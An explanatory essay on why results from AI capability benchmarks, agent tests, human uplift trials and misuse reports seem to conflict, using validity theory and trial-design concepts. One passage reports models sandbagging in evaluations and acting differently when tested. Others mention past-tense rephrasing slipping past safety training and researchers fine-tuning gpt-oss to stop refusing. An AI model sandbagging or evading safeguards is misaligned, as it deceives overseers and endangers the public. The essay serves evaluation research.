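# When Evidence About Dangerous AI Capabilities Seems to Conflict: What Each Kind of Test Measures

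## Four kinds of evidence about what an AI model can do

Companies, governments and academic researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone grow a virus or break into a computer network, and their results often seem to contradict one another. For example, a model outscores experts on a biology exam, but people who use it in a laboratory do no better than people without it, and few real attacks are known.

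Suppose a treaty required its members to withhold any model that crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a rule requires some action. Two governments could then disagree about whether a model had crossed it, with both citing genuine results. One would cite the exam score as evidence that a company in the other's country had crossed the threshold. The other would deny it, citing the laboratory results or the absence of attacks.

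No treaty with such a threshold is in force. Efforts to manage AI risk remain largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts produced under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legally required.

Even so, important decisions already rest partly on the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). The US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of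 its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners to allow capability assessments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). By mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but was not releasing it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders cannot check what sort of result would count under it.

### From the bare model to the deployed system

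A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Academic groups and companies write them, and anyone with access to a model can run them. Every model gets the same questions and instructions, and a program marks the answers by the same rules, giving a percentage that can be compared with the scores of other models or human experts. Benchmarks usually test the bare model, without tools, a human partner or outside safeguards. They cost little, so developers can run them repeatedly while building a model. The exam in the opening puzzle is a benchmark. Growing a cell culture takes more than answering questions about it correctly, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

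In a scaffolded agent test, the tester wraps the model in software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model can then act as an agent. For example, it can open a file, run a command, read the error message and try something else. Companies, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests, often on programming or computer security. They set a goal inside a contained computer system and record how often the agent reaches it. Some convert the result into the time a person would need for the same work. Bengio and colleagues write that by late 2025, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. In one security competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

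Testers of agents fix the goal, the computer system and the number of attempts, and the number of attempts can decide the result. If an agent succeeds in one run out of twenty on average and the runs are independent, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty runs. A tester who reports the average success rate can expect a score of about 5%, while one who reports whether the agent ever succeeded will probably report a success. The second measure is closer to the situation of an attacker who can retry easily without being detected. The scaffold also matters, since a model with clumsy tools may fail at something it could do with good ones. Any agent score therefore partly reflects elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance.

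Human uplift trials compare people who have access to a model with similar people who do not. The uplift is the share who succeed in the first group minus the share who succeed in the second. University groups, non-profit laboratories and AI companies have run these trials. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 laboratory novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus leading models, and found no significant difference in how many completed the main sequence of tasks. Other trials take place entirely on computers, such as the one in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which gave 57 participants written, coding and agent tasks.

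In an uplift trial, the researchers fix the tasks, the time allowed, the materials and the comparator (what the model's help is compared with). Uplift has no meaning without a comparator. Suppose 30% of novices succeed with a model, 25% with an ordinary internet search and 5% with a textbook. The uplift is 5 percentage points against the internet and 25 against the textbook, with the same model and the same people. Trials are slow. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from June to August 2025 and published in February 2026, so their results describe models from the previous summer.

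The last kind of evidence, the misuse report, is a published account of someone using a deployed AI system to do or attempt harm. Many come from the company that operates the system, whose staff notice suspicious activity, close the accounts and later describe the case. Others come from security researchers, journalists and public incident databases. Because nobody controls the conditions, the model, the user's skill and the target differ from case to case. The system's safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) are normally switched on. Researchers who run uplift trials may remove some of these, as Hong and colleagues did when they used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

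Misuse reports describe incidents and sometimes count them, but they rarely give a rate, because nobody knows how many people tried. Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. But a report exists only if somebody made the attempt, somebody else noticed, and one of them published. A small number of reports could mean that the models don't help, that safeguards work, that few people want to do the harm, or that detection is poor. Detection is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside a company's monitoring.

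Expert red-teaming fits within these four kinds of evidence, and where it fits depends on what the team works with. A red team is a group, often of specialists in the relevant field, who act as adversaries and search for dangerous outputs or ways around safeguards. Unlike a fixed benchmark, they can adapt their approach to the system they are testing. Biologists who question a model without safeguards learn about the bare model, but their findings are harder to compare across models because they have no fixed list of questions. Hackers who direct a model equipped with tools are running an informal agent test. A team that attacks the finished product examines the same system a misuse report would cover, but before release and with hired attackers. Red-teaming is an uplift trial only if it includes a comparison group.

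Red teaming typically shows that there is at least one way to get a model to do something dangerous. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low, and that the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome.

### Construct, internal and external validity

Psychologists developed a vocabulary for these problems decades before language models existed. Suppose a school uses a multiple-choice test to find out whether an app improves its pupils' spelling. The test might measure only the ability to recognise a correct spelling, rather than the ability to spell. That would be a problem of construct validity, which is how far a test measures the property, called the construct, that its users say it measures.

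Suppose the pupils with the app score higher. If the keener pupils chose to install it, their keenness may explain the gap. Internal validity concerns whether the app caused the difference in that school and that term, while external validity concerns whether it would also raise scores for adults, or for children learning a second language.

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that met between 1950 and 1954. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Before then, researchers had often checked a test against a criterion. For example, a worker's score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in whether the worker can manipulate blocks. This method does not work for a quality such as anxiety,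 which has no single outcome accepted as the standard. Researchers must then rely on many indirect findings, including correlations that should appear if their interpretation is right and others that should not.

The paper warns that when two tests supposedly measure the same construct but disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test or the formulation of the construct. This warning fits disputes about AI tests well. The more lifelike measure is not automatically the more accurate one, either. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl observed, a psychologist who met a high-scoring child whose teachers had a low opinion of the child would look for whatever was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's work.

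The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the concepts of internal and external validity in 1957. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) says that internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference "in this specific experimental instance", while external validity concerns the populations, settings and variables to which the effect generalises. Increasing one often reduces the other, because the tight control that isolates a cause tends to make a setting unlike the world outside.

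In 1979, Thomas Cook and Campbell added construct validity and statistical conclusion validity to the scheme. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the supposed cause and effect vary together at all. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, then widened construct validity to cover the people and settings in a study as well as its treatments and outcomes. Under that definition, "novice" is also a construct. Most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues were undergraduates, so someone has to argue that they represent the kind of person a rule is meant to guard against.

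Shadish and colleagues also insist that validity is a property of inferences, not methods, so neither a randomised trial nor a multiple-choice exam is valid or invalid in itself. The exam may be an excellent measure of what a model can state about viruses but a poor measure of which viruses a student could grow with the model's help.

### How well benchmarks measure what their authors name

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, is the largest check of construct validity in this field. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old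 one. For each article, they recorded the definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure, the choice of tasks, the scoring method and the claims made from the results.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Among those definitions, 47.8% were contested because the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible meanings or no clear one. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes one resulting error, in which people conclude that a model has a doctor's expertise because it does well on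 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

These counts have limits. A second reviewer checked a sample of 46 articles, and agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). More important for dangerous capabilities, the review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it may miss tests that companies released without peer review. The review is good evidence about the field's general practices, but only indirect evidence about any particular test for weapons-related skill.

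In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that ranks high on one should rank high on the other. For safety concepts, rankings within a group often correlated only weakly. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often correlated as strongly between groups as within them, so the separate labels may not refer to separate abilities. One well-known social bias benchmark correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

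Low agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad, because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, they may be based on different and equally defensible interpretations of the same word. This is a construct mismatch, in which two results concern different constructs but people describe them in the same words. Their study found this pattern among single-exchange tests of bare models, without tools, human users or safeguards.

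Tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap." One cause is that multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, much as Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. Benchmarks can also miss errors that appear in use. In one study, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training.

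Most of these faults make a model look more capable or safer than it is in use, but others make it look less capable. In experiments, models have scored below their real ability during evaluations (sandbagging), and they now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A low score on a dangerous task can therefore come from a weak model, poor elicitation, or a capable model that behaved differently because it was being tested.

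## The case for asking what was measured before asking who is right

Faults like these can make a single test misleading, but results can also seem to conflict when every test was well designed and honestly reported. If one nurse records a patient's temperature as 39°C at noon and another records 37°C at midnight, both readings can be correct, because the temperature may have changed in between.

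The mismatch argument applies the same reasoning to tests of AI models. Two results contradict each other only if they cannot both be true and they concern the same system, user, task, safeguards, scoring, comparator and date. If they differ in any of these respects in a way that could change the outcome, both may be correct. In the dispute between the two governments, the exam score and the laboratory trial may both be accurate, in which case the governments disagree about which one matters under the treaty.

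Some of these differences are easy to overlook, such as how work is scored. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed automatic tests. The comparison group can also change over time. When METR (2026) tried to repeat an earlier trial with programmers, many more of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still agree may differ from those who agreed a year earlier.

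Every test result is an estimate, so two results can differ by chance without meeting the condition that they "cannot both be true." Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts (40%) in one laboratory and 11 of 20 (55%) in another, under identical conditions. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size in so few attempts, so there is no conflict to explain yet.

No two tests are identical, so if any difference could explain away a conflict, no result would count against another. Anyone who attributes a conflict to a difference between tests should name the difference and give a reason to think it changes the success rate.

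### Writing the quantity down

The quantity behind most of these results is a probability:

P(success | model, tools, person, safeguards, task)

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that an attempt succeeds given a particular model, its tools, its user, the safeguards in place and the task. The scoring rule defines success. The date determines which versions of the model and tools are meant and what the user already knows. The task includes the time and number of attempts allowed.

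In a benchmark, the tester chooses the model and the task, and usually includes no tools, person or outside safeguards, although the model itself may still refuse. In an agent test, the tester adds tools but still no person. A computer must be able to set up the task, and usually a program must be able to mark it. Companies train models on tasks that a program can mark, so it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating how well a model will do in real work, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

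An uplift trial fills in the person, but it needs two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success | model, tools, person, safeguards, task) − P(success | no model, tools, person, task)

The two groups being compared should differ only in whether they have the model. If the group with the model also received a day's training, the difference between their results would combine the effects of the model and the training.

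Benchmark and agent scores are each a single success rate, while uplift is the difference between two success rates. The same model can therefore have a high score and provide little uplift at the same time. Misuse reports rarely give a rate, so they usually can't be expressed as either a score or an uplift.

Suppose four results for one model look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Model | Tools | Person | Safeguards | Task | Success rate |
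|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | yes | none | none | off | biology exam questions | 90% |
| Agent test | yes | scaffold | none | off | biology project on a computer | 40% |
| Uplift trial, group with the model | yes | internet | novice | off | laboratory procedure | 10% |
| Uplift trial, comparison group | no | internet | novice | none needed | same laboratory procedure | 8% |

One journalist could write that the model does very well on biology exams, another that it fails at most biology projects, and a third that it raises novices' success in the laboratory by only 2 percentage points. All three would be right, because the first is reporting how many exam questions the model answers correctly, the second how many projects it completes, and the third how much more often novices succeed with the model than without it.

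A second team's trial would contradict the first if it used the same model, similar novices and the same procedure, but 45% of the novices with the model succeeded, compared with 8% of those without it. If both trials were large, either one of them must have gone wrong or they must have differed in a way that nobody recorded.

The success rate with the model can be high while the uplift is small, even on the same task. If 90% of novices completed some easier procedure with the model and 88% completed it without, the uplift would be only 2 percentage points. But uplift cannot be larger than the success rate of the group with the model, because the comparison group cannot score below zero. If only 10% of novices succeed with the model, the uplift for that group and task can be at most 10 points.

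Small differences are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 10% from 8% with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. A trial of that size can show that a model does not greatly improve what novices can do, but the model might still help them a little.

### Subtracting or dividing

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of "harmful capability uplift", meaning how much more harm a person could do with a leading AI model than with the ordinary tools already available. Its main metric, U, divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, instead of subtracting one from the other. In the invented trial, dividing the two success rates gives a U of 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25.

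The choice between a ratio and a difference can change how a result sounds. If a model raises a success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, U is 5 and the difference is 0.4 percentage points. If it raises the rate from 16% to 80%, U is still 5, but the difference is 64 percentage points. The ratio is more informative about rare and catastrophic acts, where a fivefold increase in a tiny chance may matter a great deal. It is less informative when many people succeed anyway, because once more than 20% of the comparison group succeed, the ratio can't reach 5 without the other success rate exceeding 100%.

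If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, and say it calls for the highest level of scrutiny. But in a small trial, it may be luck. If 5% of novices can do the task unaided, a comparison group of 20 has about a 36% chance of including none of them.

They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry a safety official, such as U ≥ 5. An effect that large is much easier to detect than a small one. If 8% of the comparison group succeeded, a fivefold increase would mean 40% with the model, and roughly 40 people per group would be enough. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. Based on a trial of its procedure with volunteers, it concludes that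 uplift studies should describe how a model changes what people do, and that designing them around statistical power makes no sense. Description is probably the better guide for designing safeguards, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups, all doing the same tasks: people with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone group shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. Researchers can also use it to calculate a second ratio, S, which divides the performance of people with the AI by the better of the other two groups' performances. A value above 1 means that people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Nobody could calculate S from the invented table, because the agent and the novices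 did different tasks.

Their survey of published trials contains two results that the mismatch argument does not easily explain. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the document that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic reported a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for people drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later card reported a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant, for the same model on a task that the survey describes in the same words. The participants or the marking may have differed, or the gap may be due to chance. According to the survey, neither card gave a sample size, so outsiders have little basis for choosing among these explanations.

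The word "uplift" causes some of the confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses. The research organisation RAND has applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, which involve no human participants. The guidelines avoid the word as a main label, partly because it suggests that AI always helps, when access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

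### Why the numbers need not fall at each step

In the invented table, the success rate falls from the exam to the agent to the novice. The formula doesn't require each more realistic test to give a lower number, so the exam score is not necessarily a ceiling.

Adding a person can raise the success rate above what the model achieves alone. A model alone has no hands to carry out a laboratory procedure, so any novice who succeeds with its help raises the rate above zero. On a computer task, a person may notice that the model has misunderstood the goal and correct it. But people can also lower the rate by asking the wrong question, ignoring a correct answer or trusting a wrong one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for example, the model gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, which confused them considerably. Biology trials have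 produced results in both directions.

The usefulness of tools varies in the same way. A program that runs code greatly helps a model analyse a long genetic sequence, but hardly helps it answer a multiple-choice question about how a virus spreads. A search tool that returns an unreliable page may cause the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

Safeguards lower the success rate only if they stop attempts that would have succeeded. If a filter catches 90% of dangerous requests, a user who can try 20 times still has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one through, assuming each try is independent and nobody closes the account. The same filter is far more effective if the company bans the user after the second blocked request. The success rate of the deployed system may therefore be close to that of the unprotected one or far below it, and a test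 with the safeguards switched off cannot show which.

A low agent score also doesn't prove that people using the same model will fail. Finding out requires a test with human participants, because an agent that succeeds in 40% of its runs might succeed in 60% with a competent person checking its work, or in 10% with a novice who keeps interrupting it.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

When two results measure different things, we still need to judge how much each can support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give a method for this in *Measurement to Meaning*. Like Shadish and colleagues, they judge the validity of each claim separately. Their example is a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Someone might conclude that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Both conclusions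 rest on the same evidence, but the second goes much further beyond it.

They distinguish claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something that people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook. They use "construct" only for abstract qualities such as mathematical reasoning, though the word can also mean any property a test is meant to measure. The wider the gap between what the tester measured and what the claim is about, the stronger the evidence has to be.

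How much the invented exam score of 90% proves depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model will do well on other exam questions of the same kind, the score nearly proves it. A tester would only have to check that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds for other sets of questions. If the claim is that the model will help novices complete a laboratory procedure, the exam didn't measure that, so the tester needs evidence that exam scores predict it. For instance, a researcher could check whether novices in trials succeeded more often with models that had higher exam scores. If the claim is that the model has "dangerous biological capability", the tester must first say what that phrase includes, then show that the exam measures it and not something else, such as recall of textbook material.

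Each claim depends on a bridging assumption about how the result in the setting tested applies to the setting that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest how researchers might test one such assumption. Researchers would fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from a set of benchmark scores, use it to estimate the uplift of each new AI model, and run a human trial when the estimate crossed a set limit. This would save a lot of time if it worked. But fitting the statistical model requires many good trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the existing ones are few, mostly small and hard to compare.

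Salaudeen and colleagues do not dismiss imperfect tests, since a score that fails to show general reasoning may still support a narrower claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, reduces the method to three questions for officials: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

Drug regulators have made such statements more exact. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US version of an international guideline that regulators and drug companies finalised in 2019, recommends that trial planners define an estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect the trial is meant to estimate. The description should name the treatment and its alternative, the patients, the outcome measured in each patient, and the summary used to compare the groups, such as a difference or a ratio.

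They should also decide how to handle "intercurrent events", which are things that happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug or take a second one. The planners might count that patient's outcome regardless, to estimate the effect of prescribing the drug. Or they might ask what would have happened if the second drug had not been available. These are different questions, and their answers can differ within the same trial.

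Trials of AI have intercurrent events too. Suppose only a quarter of the novices given access to the model in the invented trial ever consulted it, and that access made no difference to the rest. The uplift from offering the model is still 2 points, 10% against 8%. But that gain all came from a quarter of the group, so the uplift among people who would use the model if they had it is 8 points (2 ÷ 0.25). A regulator thinking about the general public might want the first number, while one thinking about a determined attacker, who would certainly use the model, should want something closer to the second.

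*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* brings much of this into AI research through a template for reporting results. The invented result would read roughly like this: among novices attempting this laboratory procedure, assignment to this model increased completion by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a stated range of uncertainty, compared with internet access alone, over the period of the trial. Any wider conclusion needs further evidence. Reporting the result this way makes it hard to mistake for a claim about exam questions.

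Exact definitions don't end every argument. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists topics in the drug guideline that still required clarification six years after its adoption.

### Who actually makes the argument

Most of these authors supply parts of the mismatch argument without making it. Salaudeen and colleagues explain how to check one piece of evidence against one claim, and for simplicity they restrict their method to a single measurement at a time. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that models with strong benchmark scores often fail conspicuously in use, but their aim is to persuade developers and governments to run more human trials, not to reconcile different kinds of evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes a little closer to the argument when it warns that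 a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will perform better.

In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel attributes some of the wide divergence in views about AI's abilities to broken measuring tools. The mismatch argument is different because it would hold even if every test were sound. The FDA guideline comes very close to that argument, though it concerns medicines. It warns that comparing data from different sources can mislead if nobody specifies which estimand each one addresses.

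Becker, Rush and colleagues come closest to making this argument about AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In their programming trial, which METR later tried to repeat, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although models were doing well on software benchmarks. They point out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and need little background knowledge, and they warn readers not to generalise from their own unusual setting. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by Becker likewise presents field experiments as a complement to benchmarks. But Becker and colleagues also read the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than common benchmarks suggest. On that reading, the two results bear on the same question, and the benchmarks overestimated AI's capability.

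## Rival views: rank the evidence, or treat the conflict as real

Showing that two tests measured different things may not settle a dispute, because one of the tests may also be wrong. Becker and colleagues, for example, suspected that benchmarks can overestimate a model's ability. Even if both tests are right, a government deciding whether to withhold the model still has to choose how much weight to give each result. Some researchers would give the most weight to evidence from settings closest to the harm. Others would base the decision on the most alarming credible result. Still others doubt that the results are compatible and would look for a fault in one of the tests.

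### Giving most weight to the evidence closest to the harm

People fear that someone will use a model to start an outbreak, and the model's exam score matters only as far as it helps predict that. Making that prediction from an exam score requires assuming that the model's advice would be as good in a real laboratory, that a novice would know what to ask, and that the novice could carry out the instructions. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. A trial in which novices do the laboratory work replaces these assumptions with observations. Doctors likewise put more trust in a drug trial that counts heart attacks than in one that measures only cholesterol, because a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks.

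Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, comes close to this position in a February 2026 essay for METR. He writes that trial results may well be "first among equals." But he says letting his trial replace other safety tests would be a mistake, and he wants policymakers to consider all the evidence.

In his account, trials became more important because benchmark scores could no longer help rule out serious risk. Until recently, a company could cite its model scoring below experts on biology benchmarks as evidence against such risk. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

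A company can't run a long trial for every model, though. It usually has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release, and four new leading models came out during Righetti's trial. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check how well benchmarks predict what people can do. Companies would keep using benchmarks for models released in between. This only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, so it would not work for a model that anyone can download and keep.

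Money is a smaller obstacle to running a trial than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Skilled staff are harder to find, and the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

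Experts and practised forecasters predicted the trial's results before they came out. Righetti reports that the outcome surprised most of them and led several to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Respondents also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. So even people who took the trial seriously did not expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift.

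But trials also have problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift trials or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Three will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of outside researchers.

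A model can change during a trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a company updates its model halfway through a three-month trial, the result is an average over two different systems. If the update reaches only some participants, the comparison between groups may also be unfair.

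Users differ in skill, and their skill changes. One interviewee expected a person who had never used a chatbot to gain little from one, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. This matters for a treaty because a model can stay in use for years. Another interviewee pointed out that trials measure how well people can use AI now, while those concerned with safety often want to know how well people will use it a few years after release.

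The tools available to the comparison group also change over time. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, and many ordinary tools now include AI. If researchers let the comparison group use whatever is normal at the time, the measured uplift of each new model may stay small while the absolute ability of people using AI keeps rising. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem.

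Participants in the comparison group can also cheat by using the model, which is easier than getting hold of the drug in a drug trial. Suppose 30% of novices succeed with a model and 10% without it, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate rises to 15% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%), and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15.

A trial also can't cover every route to a harmful result. Researchers have to pick a few tasks to keep the study manageable, and an interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different. Participants know whether they have the model, and their expectations may affect how they perform.

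Many of these problems would make uplift look smaller than it would be for a determined attacker. Righetti worries that his own trial may have understated uplift in the same way. In that trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. He adds that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

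Under the mismatch argument, closeness to the harm still matters, but a test can be close in one respect and distant in another. The laboratory trial was close in its physical work but less so in its participants, who were mostly undergraduates with a fixed number of weeks. A misuse report involves a real attacker, but usually one facing a company's safeguards, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if someone stole the model and ran it without those safeguards. Which test is closest therefore depends on the threat. For a rule about novices growing viruses, the laboratory trial is probably the best single piece of evidence. For a rule about experienced virologists, a written planning exercise with real virologists might be more informative, even though it involves no lab work.

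### Letting the strongest credible result decide

A model that repeatedly fails a task might still be able to do it with a different prompt, a better tool or further training, whereas one success proves that it can. On this view, a single sound result showing a dangerous ability should outweigh any number of failed trials.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He was calling for an international effort to slow or pause the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people in every field, but the same logic applies to studies of novices in laboratories.

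Another argument is based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much damage as needlessly withholding a safe one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, withholding it is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. A regulator who accepts those numbers doesn't need proof of danger. One credible warning might push the probability over 1%, and a few reassuring trials might not bring it back down. The conclusion depends heavily on the ratio, though. If the damage were only three times as great, the cut-off would be 25%.

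Testers can deliberately look for the strongest result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. A user with the model's files can train it to stop refusing, so testing the planned release version would have revealed little about misuse. The researchers therefore trained the model themselves, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

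The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on computer security challenges. The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The security version barely improved. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several steps, no model in the comparison succeeded without hints. Overall, both versions did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for serious risk.

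Wallace and colleagues also asked what an attacker could achieve through persistence alone. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-funded group might manage that many if it were using its own computers to search published code for weaknesses. An attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system would probably be deterred from making so many attempts.

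These results helped OpenAI decide to release the model, so Wallace and colleagues don't share Krueger's view that tests cannot provide reassurance. They write that poor performance on their security tests strongly indicates that a model lacks skills needed for autonomous attacks. That is reasonable if the testers tried harder than a real attacker would. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's best performance, since their training data were limited and their scaffolds were simple. They also warn that successive open releases could each add only a little risk over the previous one but add a lot in total.

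A related argument is that models will give dangerous help to experts before they give it to novices. An expert knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so a model that fills one gap in the expert's knowledge may be enough. If so, a government that waits for novices to succeed in trials will act too late. Past attackers have included people with advanced scientific training, such as members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

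But there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. A country with 50 million untrained adults and 50,000 trained biologists would have about 50 willing novices and, on average, 0.05 willing experts. Assuming equal harm per attack, experts would be the greater danger only if each willing expert with a model was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as each willing novice. That could well be true today, if novices almost never succeed, but it would stop being true if models became good enough to guide novices through the work.

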